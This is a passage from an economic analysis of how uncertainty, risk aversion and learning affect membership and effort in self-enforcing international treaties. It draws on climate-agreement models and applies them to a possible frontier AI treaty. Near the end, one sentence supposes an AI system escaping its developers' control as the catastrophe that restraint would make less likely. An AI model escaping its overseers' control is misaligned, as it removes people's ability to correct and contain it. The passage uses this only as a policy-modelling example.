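In the simulation behind these numbers, Boucher and Bramoullé use a relative risk aversion of 0.5 and raise the severe value of b step by step, lowering its probability so that the average stays at 111. At first, ten countries still sign and all make the full effort. When the severe value passes a certain threshold, one country drops out, and each remaining member's effort falls sharply because nine countries are less willing to act than ten. As the severe value rises further, the nine increase their effort again.

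This treaty is unusually easy to break with these numbers. When b averages 111, a unit of activity is worth 1,000 to the country that carries it out and does 999 in harm to a group of nine. Nine members therefore lose almost nothing on average by stopping, and a slight dislike of risk can be enough to make them stop without a tenth member. If the average were 115, nine members would stop even if b were certain, and the treaty would start with nine members.

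Ulph and colleagues report a less delicate case. They have 20 countries, for each of which a unit of emissions is worth 1, and the harm per unit to each country is either 0.0615 or 0.1289, with equal probability. Eleven countries would sign if they were risk-neutral, and eight would if they knew the harm was high. As relative risk aversion rises, membership moves from one to the other:

| Relative risk aversion | Signatories | Effort of each | Total effort |
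|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.92 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The table shows both halves of the theory. Wherever membership stays the same from one row to the next, effort rises or is already at its maximum. Ten signatories go from 0.55 to full effort, and eight go from 0.92 to full effort. The ten-member treaties alone would suggest that caution is good for the climate. But total effort never gets back to 11, because a country leaves each time the smaller group becomes willing to do enough.

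Ulph and colleagues also drew 500,000 sets of parameters at random. With relative risk aversion of 0.05, membership was below its risk-neutral level in about 21 percent of cases. This rose to 84 percent of cases with risk aversion of 2.5 and 90 percent with risk aversion of 20. In nearly all of that 90 percent, membership had fallen to its lower limit, the number that would sign if the severe harm were certain. In most of the remaining 10 percent, the upper and lower limits were equal, so membership could not fall. The large drops in Proposition 10 therefore don't require extreme outside activity, although a relative risk aversion of 20 is very high.

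### More members for a public good

In the public good version, where uncertainty lowers the effort of any given group, these effects are reversed. The risk that others will cut back if a member leaves keeps that member in the treaty and can attract new ones. Boucher and Bramoullé show that membership is at least c/b̄ and less than c/b_L + 1, and never lower than under certainty (Proposition 4). If the maximum contribution is large enough and the utility function meets some technical conditions, a treaty whose membership is the smallest whole number at or above c/b_L is stable, and all its members contribute in full (Proposition 5).

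In the five-country example, both versions have three members when b is certain, but they diverge when it is uncertain. Suppose b is either 3 or 6 and countries are very risk-averse, with A = 1. In the public bad version, two countries sign and both stop completely. In the public good version, three signatories would contribute only about 0.15 each, because they would lose money if b turned out to be 3. With four signatories, they would gain even then, since four times 3 is more than the cost of 10, so all four would contribute in full. The fourth country knows this and joins. A fifth would add only its own contribution, so it stays out.

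Compared with no treaty, the public bad treaty is worth 20 to the five countries on average and the public good treaty is worth 40. Under certainty, both are worth 30. The difference appears only when caution is strong. At A = 0.12, the public good treaty has the same three members at full effort as under certainty. At A = 0.2, it still has three members, but each contributes 0.77 and the treaty is worth only about 23. The fourth country joins when A exceeds about 0.63.

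Boucher and Bramoullé also simulate this version with 100 countries and c = 1,000. The average b is 991 and the good outcome is 992, so even a country acting alone gets back almost as much as it gives up by contributing. Under certainty, two countries sign. They then make the bad outcome worse while keeping the average fixed. When the bad outcome reaches 100, its probability is only about 1 in 900, yet a treaty with ten members is stable. Welfare falls gradually while membership is constant but jumps each time another country signs, and it ends much higher than under certainty.

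In that simulation, a second treaty also becomes stable when the bad outcome is 100 or lower. It has fewer members, less effort and lower welfare, and countries could get stuck in it. Reducing uncertainty a little might then help by eliminating this worse treaty, even though reducing it further would shrink the better one. Multiple stable treaties were common in the many other simulations of the public good version, especially when risk or risk aversion was high. No simulation of the public bad version had more than one stable treaty.

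### Three effects on welfare

Uncertainty about a public bad affects countries' welfare in three ways. Risk-averse countries dislike the uncertainty itself. A given number of signatories may make more effort, which raises welfare, but fewer countries may sign, which lowers it. Boucher and Bramoullé measure welfare as the sum of all countries' expected utilities, but the size of each effect is easier to see if we instead add up the guaranteed payoffs that countries would accept in place of their uncertain ones.

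In the five-country example at A = 0.12, the effects of uncertainty are these:

| Step | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| b is certain, three members make the full effort | −20 | |
| b becomes uncertain, membership and effort stay the same | −22.5 | −2.5 |
| Membership falls to two, who do what a pair would do if b were certain (nothing) | −66.1 | −43.6 |
| The pair raises its effort to 0.575 as insurance | −48.1 | +18.0 |

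Most of the damage comes from losing one member, and very little comes from the dislike of risk. The pair's extra effort offsets less than half of the damage from losing that member. At A = 0.2 the pair stops completely and offsets more, but the total still falls from −20 to −39.7. If all three countries stayed in, it would fall by only 4.3.

Bramoullé and Treich found that uncertainty can make countries acting alone better off, but those countries have no treaty for it to weaken. Boucher and Bramoullé find a similar gain as long as participation doesn't change. In their simulation, after uncertainty has damaged the treaty by reducing membership to nine, further uncertainty leads the nine to do more, and welfare rises for a while. Then their effort levels off, and welfare falls again because countries dislike risk.

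### The multiplier

The same arithmetic also gives the value of reducing uncertainty before negotiations begin. A single decision-maker would gain only from facing less risk. With a treaty, reducing uncertainty can also bring in another signatory, because a smaller group is no longer willing to act by itself and needs another country to make the effort worthwhile. Boucher and Bramoullé call this a multiplier effect.

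In the example at A = 0.12, if the same three countries signed either way, removing the uncertainty would be worth 2.5 in total to the five countries, as relief from risk. It is worth 28.1, about eleven times as much, because it also brings back the third member and restores full effort. At A = 0.2 it is worth 19.7, between four and five times as much as the relief from risk. Reducing uncertainty is worth more than the relief from risk only if the reduction is large enough to change membership or effort. In the 3-or-6 case at A = 0.12, narrowing the range to 3.5 or 5 would be enough, since a pair would then do nothing and the third country would have to sign. In the 100-country world with three members, a slightly narrower range might bring in nobody.

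Less uncertainty helps because it makes small groups of countries less willing to act. If a negotiator convinced two cautious governments that the worst case was less bad than they feared and the mild case less mild, they would do less, and the threat of this would bring in the third government.

All of this assumes that the spread narrows while the average stays at 4, but research usually changes the average too. A study that settled the question in this example would show that b is either 3 or 6. Four countries would sign if b is 3 and two would sign if it is 6, so the benefit of the study depends on when its results arrive.

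For a public good, the advice is reversed, because reducing uncertainty can reduce membership. At A = 1, removing uncertainty would shrink the treaty from four members to three and lower its average value from 40 to 30. A government would want to know which of the two versions applies before funding research to help a negotiation.

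## Where the result weakens or reverses

So far, countries have known what their own activity is worth to them and have been unsure only about the harm. This assumption fits frontier AI poorly, because nobody knows how valuable further development will be either. Boucher and Bramoullé therefore extend the model so that this value, c, is uncertain too. It equals either c_L or c_H, independently of b. Two conditions must still hold in every case. A country acting alone must prefer the cap, so c_L is above b_H, and full cooperation must be worthwhile, so n × b_L is above c_H.

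### When the cost of restraint is uncertain

In the five-country example, let c be 7 or 13 with equal probability, so its average is still 10, and let b be 3 or 6 as before. Of the four possible combinations, restraint is most worthwhile when harm is severe (b_H = 6) and the activity turns out to be worth little (c_L = 7). In that case, a group of k members gains from restraint if k exceeds c_L/b_H. In a smaller group, restraint doesn't pay in any of the four cases, so nobody makes an effort. The lower bound on membership is therefore c_L/b_H instead of c/b_H.

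The upper limit is unchanged, by the same argument with c replaced by its average, c̄. So uncertainty about both harm and cost still cannot raise participation above its level under certainty.

Uncertain costs can break up a treaty that would survive uncertain harm. Suppose A = 0.1. If c is certain and one of three countries leaves, the remaining two would each make an effort of only 0.19, so the third country stays in and all three stop. If c is 7 or 13, the remaining two would each make an effort of about 0.61. That is enough for the third country to leave and rely on them, and the total expected payoff falls from −20 to about −38. The pair does more because the value of its own activity is now uncertain. With constant absolute risk aversion, the members behave as if activity were worth about 9.65, slightly less than its average value.

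Membership may fall further when outsiders are very active. Boucher and Bramoullé show that membership in that case lies between c_L/b_H and c̄/b_H, each rounded up to a whole number, if absolute risk aversion is constant or falls with wealth (Proposition 14). In their 100-country world with a severe b of 450, c̄/b_H is 2.2, which rounds up to three. If c could be as low as 800, c_L/b_H would be about 1.8, which rounds up to two.

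They warn that membership may not fall all the way to the lower figure. A heavy background loss makes countries act as if severe harm were certain, but they still don't know c, so a small group may keep some activity in case it proves valuable. Another country might then join to end that activity. With constant absolute risk aversion, however, their own formula implies that this stops happening. As q_max grows, the activity that the group keeps approaches a fixed amount, so a newcomer can gain only a limited amount from the others but must give up more and more. With enough outside activity, membership does fall to the lower figure.

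In the public good version, contributing is least worthwhile when the benefit is low (b_L) and the cost is high (c_H). If the maximum contribution is large enough and some technical conditions hold, a treaty with c_H/b_L members, rounded up, is stable, and its members contribute in full (Proposition 12). In the five-country example c_H/b_L is 4.33, so sufficiently cautious countries could sustain a treaty of all five.

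### Prudence

When only b was uncertain, a wider spread always moved effort in the same direction. When c is uncertain as well, it may not. A wider spread makes activity riskier, which is a reason to cut it. But it also exposes members to more risk overall, which gives prudent countries, those that want a reserve against risk, a reason to keep up an activity that is beneficial on average.

Boucher and Bramoullé use two measures of prudence. Absolute prudence is −U‴/U″, where U″ and U‴ are the second and third derivatives of the utility function, and relative prudence is the same ratio multiplied by the payoff. In the public good version, any increase in uncertainty about b or c lowers effort or leaves it unchanged if relative prudence is at most 2 (Proposition 11). In the public bad version, any such increase raises effort or leaves it unchanged if absolute prudence is at most

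2 / [n × q_max × (c_H − b_L)]

(Proposition 13). This is the more demanding condition, because signatories also bear the background risk from outsiders.

In the example, the limit on absolute prudence is 0.04. With constant absolute risk aversion, absolute prudence equals A, so the condition holds only when A is at most 0.04. Countries with so little risk aversion make no effort in a pair anyway. Yet uncertain costs raised the pair's effort at A = 0.1, so the result can hold well outside the condition that guarantees it.

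Greater risk aversion also no longer has a clear effect in the public bad version. If b is 6 and c is 13, the pair is badly off, but each unit of activity still brings it a net gain of 1. A more cautious pair gives more weight to bad outcomes, and in this bad outcome restraint leaves the pair worse off. Boucher and Bramoullé get a clear prediction only by using the economist Stephen Ross's stricter definition of "more risk-averse". The usual definition is still enough in the public good version.

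### What restraint does to the spread of income

Hong and Karp's variance condition, from *International Environmental Agreements with Endogenous or Exogenous Risk*, gives a more general way to tell which direction to expect, as long as each country makes a definite decision about joining. (The condition doesn't cover harms whose probability depends on what countries do, such as the shift in environmental damage in Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*.)

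*International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph, 2014) concludes from this that Boucher and Bramoullé were wrong to attribute their opposite results to the difference between a public good and a public bad. The criticism seems right about the labels, but it does not refute their propositions. Their own explanation also relies on variance, and in their model the distinction based on variance coincides with the one between a public good and a public bad.

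Effort may not work as insurance when its cost is uncertain. Boucher and Bramoullé treat the cost of restraint as the lost value of an activity, so a country that stops the activity also escapes the uncertainty about its value. If restraint instead means paying an unknown cost out of a known income, for example to replace power stations with an untried technology, effort reduces the risk from the harm but adds risk from the cost. For a pair in the five-country example, the last bit of effort increases the variance of income if the variance of the cost, c, is above 12. If c is equally likely to be 7 or 13, its variance is 9 and effort still works as insurance. If c is equally likely to be 6.2 or 13.8, its variance is about 14 and the last bit of effort adds risk.

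Forgoing AI development seems more like giving up a gamble than paying a bill of unknown size, so the original result should apply to it. The result would apply less well to a treaty that mainly required members to buy expensive safeguards of unknown cost.

### When countries join at random

All of this assumes that each country either joins or stays out with certainty, although the model doesn't determine which countries join. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, instead let every country join with the same probability, which is called a mixed strategy. A country will randomise only if joining and staying out are equally attractive, and this condition determines the probability.

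Suppose the harm is known and k members are just enough to make restraint worthwhile. A country's signature matters if exactly k − 1 others join, because it then sets the whole treaty in motion. If k or more others join, its signature is superfluous, and it gives up its own activity without getting anything more from the others. If fewer than k − 1 join, its signature makes no difference. For risk-neutral countries, the probability of joining must therefore satisfy

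(kb − c) × P(exactly k − 1 others join) = (c − b) × P(at least k others join).

In the five-country example with b = 4, the treaty has no effect unless at least three countries join. A country gains 2 by signing if its signature is decisive and loses 6 if it is superfluous. The expected gain and loss are equal when each country joins with probability 0.31. On average, about 1.6 countries then sign, and the chance of reaching three is only 18 percent.

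Hong and Karp report that risk aversion raises the probability of joining, which is the opposite of what happens when countries make definite decisions. In the example, with the harm still known, the effect is large:

| Risk aversion | Probability that each country joins | Average number of signatories | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.31 | 1.6 | 18% |
| A = 0.12 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 54% |
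| A = 0.2 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 78% |

The only risk in this case is that too few countries will join and the treaty will fail. Joining insures a country against the others staying out. If its signature is decisive, signing raises its payoff from −10 to −8, and cautious countries value that gain highly because they are badly off at the time. If its signature is unnecessary, signing lowers its payoff from 2 to −4 or from 6 to 0, but cautious countries give that loss less weight.

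This reverses the effect of risk aversion, but not necessarily that of uncertainty about the harm. If b is 3 or 6 instead of 4, the probability of joining in the example falls from 0.52 to 0.12 at A = 0.12, and from 0.66 to 0.37 at A = 0.2. At A = 0.2, for instance, two members are now enough for the treaty to act, so a country's signature is more likely to be unnecessary. In this example, Boucher and Bramoullé's warning about uncertain harm therefore still holds when countries join at random, although their warning about risk aversion doesn't.

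Whether governments behave like this is debatable. Hong and Karp cite Richard Benedick, a US negotiator of several environmental treaties, who objected that academics treat negotiation as mechanical when it is full of surprises. They also note that the randomness can represent small differences between governments that others can't observe, so governments need not actually choose at random. But countries in the model decide simultaneously, whereas real governments consult one another and can see who has already signed. This should make superfluous signatures and accidental failures rarer than in the model.

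When risk-neutral countries join at random, expected membership is lower than with definite decisions whenever c/b is above 2. Membership becomes nearly universal only as c approaches b. With ten countries, each joins with a probability above one half only if the value it gets from its activity exceeds the harm that activity does to it by less than about 1.8 percent.

### Caution strong enough to replace a treaty

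Finus and colleagues find another reversal by describing caution differently. In their model, a country values an uncertain payoff at its average minus α times its standard deviation, where α measures risk aversion. Because the payoff is linear in b, this has the same effect as replacing b with a higher, risk-adjusted harm,

b̂ = b̄ + α × (standard deviation of b).

Membership is then c/b̂ rounded up, so it falls as caution grows, as Boucher and Bramoullé would predict. But once b̂ reaches c, every country stops its activity with or without a treaty. In 100,000 simulations with between 4 and 200 countries, the average share of countries in the treaty falls from 53 percent when α is 0 to 24 percent when α is 5. It then rises to 95 percent when α is 1,000, because Finus and colleagues count cases where every country stops as full cooperation.

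This recovery is probably an artefact. In the five-country example, b̂ reaches 10 when α is about 4.2. At that point a country refuses an activity worth 10 to it, even though it knows the harm to itself will be at most 6. Caution can't justify that refusal, because the activity would leave the country better off in every possible case. In a later paper that uses expected utility, Ulph and colleagues find that outsiders always run at the cap, and the recovery disappears. Moderate values of α don't have this problem, as long as b̂ stays below the worst possible harm.

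### Curved payoffs

Boucher and Bramoullé prove their results only for linear payoffs. They conjecture that similar results hold more widely, under conditions still to be worked out, because any stable treaty depends on the remaining members doing much less if one leaves. If uncertainty makes smaller groups willing to act, the number of members needed should fall.

Uncertainty lowers participation in the linear model because membership there depends on harm, but some nonlinear models lack that link. In the model from Barrett's FAO report, where each further unit of effort costs more than the last, three countries sign however harmful the activity is. If countries are cautious in the way Finus and colleagues assume, uncertainty has the same effect as greater harm, so membership stays at three and every country does more, including those outside the treaty. In the report's ten-country case,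 a risk adjustment that raised the perceived harm by a quarter would raise total effort from 640 to 800 units.

Greater harm can also make treaties larger, whereas in the linear model it makes them smaller. In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza model countries that choose both how much to emit and how much pollution to clean up, with signatories deciding before outsiders. The harm is known in their model. They find that treaties become slightly larger when damage rises more steeply with emissions.

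That doesn't offer much hope for large treaties, though. When cleaning up is expensive, a large treaty would require its members to have negative net emissions, which Diamantoudi and colleagues rule out. When cleaning up is cheap, all countries may sign, but they would have done nearly as much on their own.

### More possible harms and unequal countries

Allowing more than two values of b weakens the theory less. Boucher and Bramoullé note that their arguments for when members make no effort or full effort, and for the existence of a stable treaty, work for any distribution of b. The upper limit on membership also holds for any distribution. But comparisons between two uncertain situations become less clear, because the effect of a wider spread or greater caution may depend on prudence and on finer features of the utility function. It is therefore safer to predict that some uncertainty won't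 raise participation above its level under certainty than to predict that more uncertainty will lower it further.

If countries differ, the outcome depends on which ones sign. Boucher and Bramoullé expect their results to survive small differences, and suspect that larger ones would make the effects of uncertainty stronger, but they prove neither. In the example, suppose instead that two of the five countries are cautious, with A = 0.2, and the other three are risk-neutral. The two cautious countries can form a stable treaty, since both will stop without a third. The three risk-neutral countries can also form a stable treaty, because none of them would act in a pair. The total payoff averages −30 with the first treaty and −20 with the second, so it would be better if the countries most worried about the harm stayed out.

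Countries may also face separate risks, so harm could be severe for some and mild for others. This makes no difference in the basic model if no country learns anything before acting and members don't compensate one another, because each country cares only about the range of harm it might suffer itself. Kolstad and Ulph have studied separate risks, but they assumed risk-neutral countries and focused mainly on the effects of learning. Countries can also disagree about the odds, which raises different problems.

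### More than one period

Boucher and Bramoullé's proofs don't cover agreements that last several periods, in which members can renegotiate, join late or change their plans as evidence arrives. They wrote in 2010 that economists had barely begun to study such agreements, even when the harm is known. Ulph and colleagues defend one-period models because a two-period model of learning gave similar results for treaty size and welfare. This is somewhat reassuring, but the countries in that model were risk-neutral, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of caution.

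Models with more than one period can also include a reason to join that one-period models lack. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, by Battaglini and Harstad, models countries that pollute and invest in green technology over many periods. Investing lets a country cut emissions more cheaply, but the country may hold back because it expects its partners to demand deeper cuts at the next negotiation. A long agreement avoids this problem, but only large groups commit to one. Participation can therefore be significant, because a member that leaves risks reducing the group to a size that commits only to a shorter agreement.

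The mechanism works only if the treaty cannot specify investment directly. If it can, most countries free-ride as before. The mechanism doesn't depend on uncertainty about the harm, so it could keep countries in a treaty when that uncertainty would otherwise reduce membership.

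## Signing before or after the evidence arrives

In most of the models so far, the amount of uncertainty could vary, but countries always learned the true harm only after they had signed and acted. Governments can choose when to negotiate, though, and some prefer to wait for better evidence. In 2001, US president George W. Bush cited the incomplete state of climate science as a reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol. The European Commission accepted that the science was uncertain, but argued that delay could make the damage worse. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from this disagreement and asks how the timing of evidence affects a treaty.

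### Three times to learn

Economists distinguish three cases by when countries learn b:

- Under no learning, they find out only after signing and choosing their effort.
- Under partial learning, they find out after signing but before choosing their effort.
- Under full learning, they find out before deciding whether to sign.

The name "partial" is slightly misleading, because countries still learn the exact value of b, just later. The initial uncertainty is the same in all three cases. In the five-country example, b is 3 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, and we assume for now that countries are risk-neutral.

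With no learning, countries respond to the average harm of 4, so three sign and stop their activity. With full learning, they know the harm before deciding whether to sign, as in the first section. Four sign if b is 3, and two sign if it is 6.

With partial learning, members can match their effort to the evidence. A group of two or three stops only if the harm is severe, whereas a group of four or five stops either way. A treaty of two is always stable. A treaty of four is a closer call. If one member leaves, the other three carry on restraining themselves only if the harm is severe. The leaver therefore loses 2 in the mild case, where the treaty stops working, and gains 4 in the severe case, where it can rely on the others. The mild case is twice as likely, so gain and loss balance exactly, and the treaty holds if an indifferent member stays. (With constant absolute risk aversion, even slight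 caution tips the member towards leaving.)

| Timing | Signatories | Total if harm is mild | Total if harm is severe | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3 | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| Full learning | 4 if mild, 2 if severe | −5 | −60 | −23.3 |
| Partial learning, small treaty | 2 | −25 | −60 | −36.7 |
| Partial learning, large treaty | 4 | −5 | −20 | −10 |

Full learning attracts more signatories on average than no learning (3.33 compared with 3), but the countries end up worse off because the agreement has one more member when the harm is mild and one fewer when it is severe. A country that stops its activity adds 5 to the total if the harm is mild and 20 if it is severe.

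### The veil of uncertainty

In this example, all countries suffer the same harm, so they learn nothing from the evidence about who will gain most from a treaty. If harm differed between countries, another argument for signing early would be that they may find it easier to agree before they know who will gain most.

The argument comes from Brennan and Buchanan's work on constitutions in the 1980s. People who don't know what position they will occupy have reason to choose a rule they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied this "veil of uncertainty" to environmental treaties, and Na and Shin (1998) built a three-country model of it. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) sets out that model and extends it to any number of countries.

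The three countries have the same costs, and each extra unit of effort costs a country more than the last. One country will benefit little from each unit of the world's effort, another moderately and the third a lot. The countries know these three values but not which country will get which.

Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3, and that q units of effort cost q²/2. Before the evidence arrives, each country expects a value of 2. If all three sign, each makes 6 units of effort and expects a payoff of 18, so their expected payoffs total 54. A country that left would also expect 18, so the full treaty is stable if we again assume that an indifferent member stays.

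Once countries know their values, the same treaty gives them payoffs of 0, 18 and 36. The first country would get 10.5 by leaving, so it leaves. No pair is stable either, so each country acts alone and their total payoff falls to 29.

With other values, two countries may cooperate after the evidence arrives, but Na and Shin found that there is never cooperation among all three. Finus and Pintassilgo extended the model to four or more countries and found that three sign if the countries don't know who will benefit, but only the two with the most to gain sign if they do.

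Ignorance about winners and losers doesn't always help. Fernandez and Rodrik found in 1991 that it can block a trade reform that would benefit people overall, as Finus and Pintassilgo noted in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (2009). Some historical evidence also favors waiting. Richard Cooper, cited by Kolstad, studied treaties against communicable diseases and concluded that countries cooperated only once they had largely resolved the uncertainty. But the countries he studied disagreed about whether the measures would work at all, which is different from not knowing who will benefit.

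Governments already know which countries have the leading frontier AI developers, so they can predict who would give up the most development under a treaty. They know much less about which countries would be harmed.

### A harm common to all

Kolstad's main results are about a harm that is uncertain but the same for every country. He uses the linear model with risk-neutral countries and compares the number of signatories.

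He first finds that uncertainty without learning tends to make the treaty smaller than its average size when the harm is known. The threshold c/b rises more when b falls than it drops when b rises by the same amount, so the average threshold across possible harms is higher than the threshold at the average harm. Rounding thresholds up to whole countries can remove this difference or even reverse it slightly.

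Learning between signing and acting can make the treaty either smaller or larger. A treaty of the size that would form if the harm were known to be severe is always stable. A larger treaty, of the size that would form if the harm were known to be mild, may also be stable. Kolstad shows that the larger treaty is impossible if the chance of severe harm is greater than b̄/c. When severe harm is likely, a country that leaves can usually count on the remaining members to act without it. In the example, the chance is 1/3 and b̄/c is 0.4, so this rule doesn't exclude the larger treaty, and whether it is stable depends on rounding.

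Kolstad also argues that it makes no difference whether countries all face the same level of harm or each draw their own after signing. This seems doubtful, because separate draws partly cancel out within a group. A pair in the example stops with probability 1/3 if the harm is shared. If each country draws its own b from the same odds, the pair stops only when both draws are severe, which has probability 1/9.

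Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found in their 2008 and 2011 papers that the average payoff is highest with no learning for a large majority of parameter values. Later papers often cite Kolstad's work as showing that learning makes countries worse off. The welfare comparison across the different timings is in the two papers with Ulph and not in Kolstad's 2003 draft.

Across Ulph and colleagues' 500,000 random sets of parameters, when countries are risk-neutral, no learning is best in just under 87 percent of cases, full learning in just over 11 percent and partial learning in about 2 percent. Yet no learning has the highest expected membership in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The pattern in the five-country example, where better information brings more signatures but a worse outcome, is therefore the usual one in this model.

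### When ignorance stops helping

Finus and Pintassilgo think these results depend on special assumptions. Their 2009 model, like Na and Shin's, has rising costs of effort. Membership then stays at three when countries are alike, as in Barrett's FAO report, so bad news can't reduce it. Evidence also lets countries do more when the harm is severe and less when it is mild, which they can't do if they must choose their effort in advance.

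For a common harm, learning therefore helps. Payoffs in this model are proportional to the square of the benefit per unit of effort. If that benefit is 3 or 6 with the same odds as before, its average square is 18. For countries that must act on the average benefit of 4, the square is only 16, so learning raises the average payoff by an eighth.

The dispute with Kolstad and Ulph therefore depends on whether countries are less willing to sign when they learn that the harm is severe. In the linear model they are less willing, because a small group will then act without them. Learning this does not make them less willing under the costs that Finus and Pintassilgo assume. Both models are very simple, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

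Ignorance still helps in Finus and Pintassilgo's model if countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. Even then, payments between members can stop countries from leaving once they learn their shares. In the three-country example, the country with a payoff of 36 could pay 11 to the first country and 0.5 to the second. It would keep 24.5, compared with 22.5 if it left, and the other two would also do slightly better than by leaving, so the full treaty would be stable again. In general, payments can keep a group together if its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving on its own. In this example, the total payoff is 54 and that sum is 51.

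The best timing, in terms of average total payoff, depends on what is uncertain:

| What is uncertain | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| How large the benefit is | Full and partial learning tie | Full and partial learning tie |
| Who gets the benefit | No learning (tied with partial if there are three countries) | No learning with four to nine countries, full learning with ten or more |
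| Both | Partial learning with up to 31 countries, full learning with more | Full learning with five or more countries |
| Who bears the cost | Partial learning | Full and partial learning tie |

The last row comes from Finus and Pintassilgo's 2010 paper. Knowing which countries have the lowest costs helps a treaty because its members can shift effort to those countries.

When a treaty allows payments between members, differences between countries can help it. When countries with equal costs act alone, those that benefit most from effort do much more, at a high cost per unit, while others leave cheap options for effort unused. A treaty can spread the effort more evenly and use the savings to pay members to stay. In the model, benefits vary more between countries as the number of countries grows, which is why full learning does best in large groups.

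Finus and Pintassilgo acknowledge that it is optimistic to assume that these payments cost nothing to arrange and that everyone knows what each member would get by leaving. Rivals in AI would find it especially hard to agree on such figures, because each has a reason to exaggerate what it would give up.

### Simulations with real regions

The models above mostly assume that countries start out identical. *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2009) uses a climate model with 12 world regions that differ in their benefits from lower emissions and their costs of cutting them, both of which are uncertain. The simulation covers 2011 to 2110 and draws the uncertain values at random 20,000 times. Each region decides once whether to join.

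Dellink and Finus measure how much of the possible gain from cooperation stable treaties achieve. Zero means that every region acts alone, and 100 percent means that all 12 cooperate fully. These are averages over five sets of assumptions:

| Timing | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.7% | 26.3% |
| Partial learning | 4.0% | 38.7% |
| Full learning | 1.2% | 63.3% |

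Without payments, treaties achieve almost nothing, no matter when the evidence arrives. They do worst under full learning, as one would expect from the veil argument, because regions that find they would gain little stay out. With payments, treaties do best under full learning, by a wide margin.

The percentages understate the value of evidence, though, because they compare each case with its own best and worst outcomes. Even regions acting alone are 37 percent better off if they know the costs and benefits before choosing how much to cut. So without payments, total welfare is higher with full learning than with no learning, despite the weaker treaties, and highest with partial learning. No learning is not the best case under any of the five sets of assumptions.

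Better evidence can lead to more pollution. Under full cooperation, learning raises welfare by almost half, but carbon dioxide concentrations in 2110 are about 3.5 percent lower without learning, because regions that don't know the costs and benefits cut emissions more on average.

The regional benefits in these simulations are partly guesswork, as Dellink and Finus say, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The large effect of payments is more convincing because it appears under all five sets of assumptions. The simulations also treat regions as risk-neutral, which leaves out risk aversion, the source of most of uncertainty's harmful effect in Boucher and Bramoullé's model.

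### When countries are cautious

Ulph and colleagues add risk aversion to Kolstad and Ulph's comparison, and it overturns the ranking. With full learning, caution has no effect on who signs, because by then no risk is left. With no learning, it can shrink the treaty, as it did in the five-country example:

| Risk aversion | Average total with no learning | Average total with full learning |
|---|---|---|
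| A = 0.05 | −20 | −23.3 |
| A = 0.12 | −38.5 | −23.3 |
| A = 0.2 | −30 | −23.3 |

The reversal doesn't require extreme risk aversion. In the random simulations, full learning already gives the highest expected utility more often than no learning does when relative risk aversion is 0.99. When it is 20, full learning is best in just under 92 percent of cases, partial learning in just under 6 percent and no learning in just over 2 percent.

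Finus and the same two colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in 2014. They concluded that learning can help when risk aversion is below a threshold but does harm above it. The results differ because of how the 2014 paper modelled caution. Above the threshold, countries facing uncertainty stop their activity even without a treaty, so evidence can only lead them to resume it. This behaviour is probably an artefact, for the reasons given in the last section, so the later result is more credible.

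Ulph and colleagues suggest that caution may explain why governments took so long to move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Ordinary free-riding would also explain the delay, and the simulations do not distinguish between the two.

The advantage of waiting is related to the multiplier effect but smaller. At A = 0.12, removing the uncertainty was worth 28.1 in guaranteed payoffs when b stayed at its average. A study that reveals whether b is 3 or 6 is worth about 14, if the two countries that would sign in the severe case also sign in the mild one.

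At A = 0.2, the study is worth almost nothing on this measure. Two countries stop in the severe case with or without the evidence, so the study improves the outcome only in the mild case, which matters little to very cautious countries. These countries may therefore do better on average by waiting, even though they place little value on the evidence in advance.

### What waiting costs

In all these models, nothing happens while countries wait for the evidence, so they lose nothing by waiting. Real countries that put off a treaty continue the harmful activity in the meantime.

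As a rough calculation, suppose the five-country game repeats every year for a fixed number of years, and an early treaty can't be revised. At A = 0.12, a treaty signed without evidence raises the average total payoff by 11.5 a year compared with no treaty. A treaty signed with full evidence raises it by 26.7 a year, but only once the evidence arrives. Waiting therefore gives a higher average payoff only if the evidence arrives in the first 57 percent of the period. At A = 0.2, the early treaty achieves more, so the evidence has to arrive in the first quarter. Risk-neutral countries should never wait in this example.

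Waiting does more damage if harm accumulates. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted early does damage in every later year, so countries that wait miss the years when cutting emissions would help most. But effort can be hard to reverse, which is a reason to wait. A country that builds expensive equipment to cut pollution can't get its money back if the harm turns out to be mild.

In a 2004 paper, Alistair Ulph studied a pollutant that builds up over two periods. According to Dellink and Finus, he found that when countries decide only once whether to join, learning can make the treaty more or less successful, depending on the average damage and how much it varies. Kolstad, describing an earlier draft, reports that the results also depend on whether countries can reconsider their membership between periods.

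If countries can reopen a treaty later, they may not have to choose between acting now and waiting. In the repeated example at A = 0.12, two countries could sign at once and gain the 11.5 a year, then reopen the treaty to everyone when the evidence arrives and gain the 26.7. This beats both alternatives as long as the early treaty doesn't affect who signs the later one. It might do so if harm accumulates, because early restraint leaves less damage for the later treaty to deal with.

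## When restraint changes the chance of catastrophe

In the five-country example, no country can affect whether b is 3 or 6, so restraint reduces the loss without changing the odds. This is a reasonable model of climate damage, most of which grows with every tonne emitted, but it fits a sudden catastrophe less well. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, the damage might be about the same regardless of how many such systems countries had built. The purpose of restraint would then be to make an escape less likely.

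### Self-insurance and self-protection

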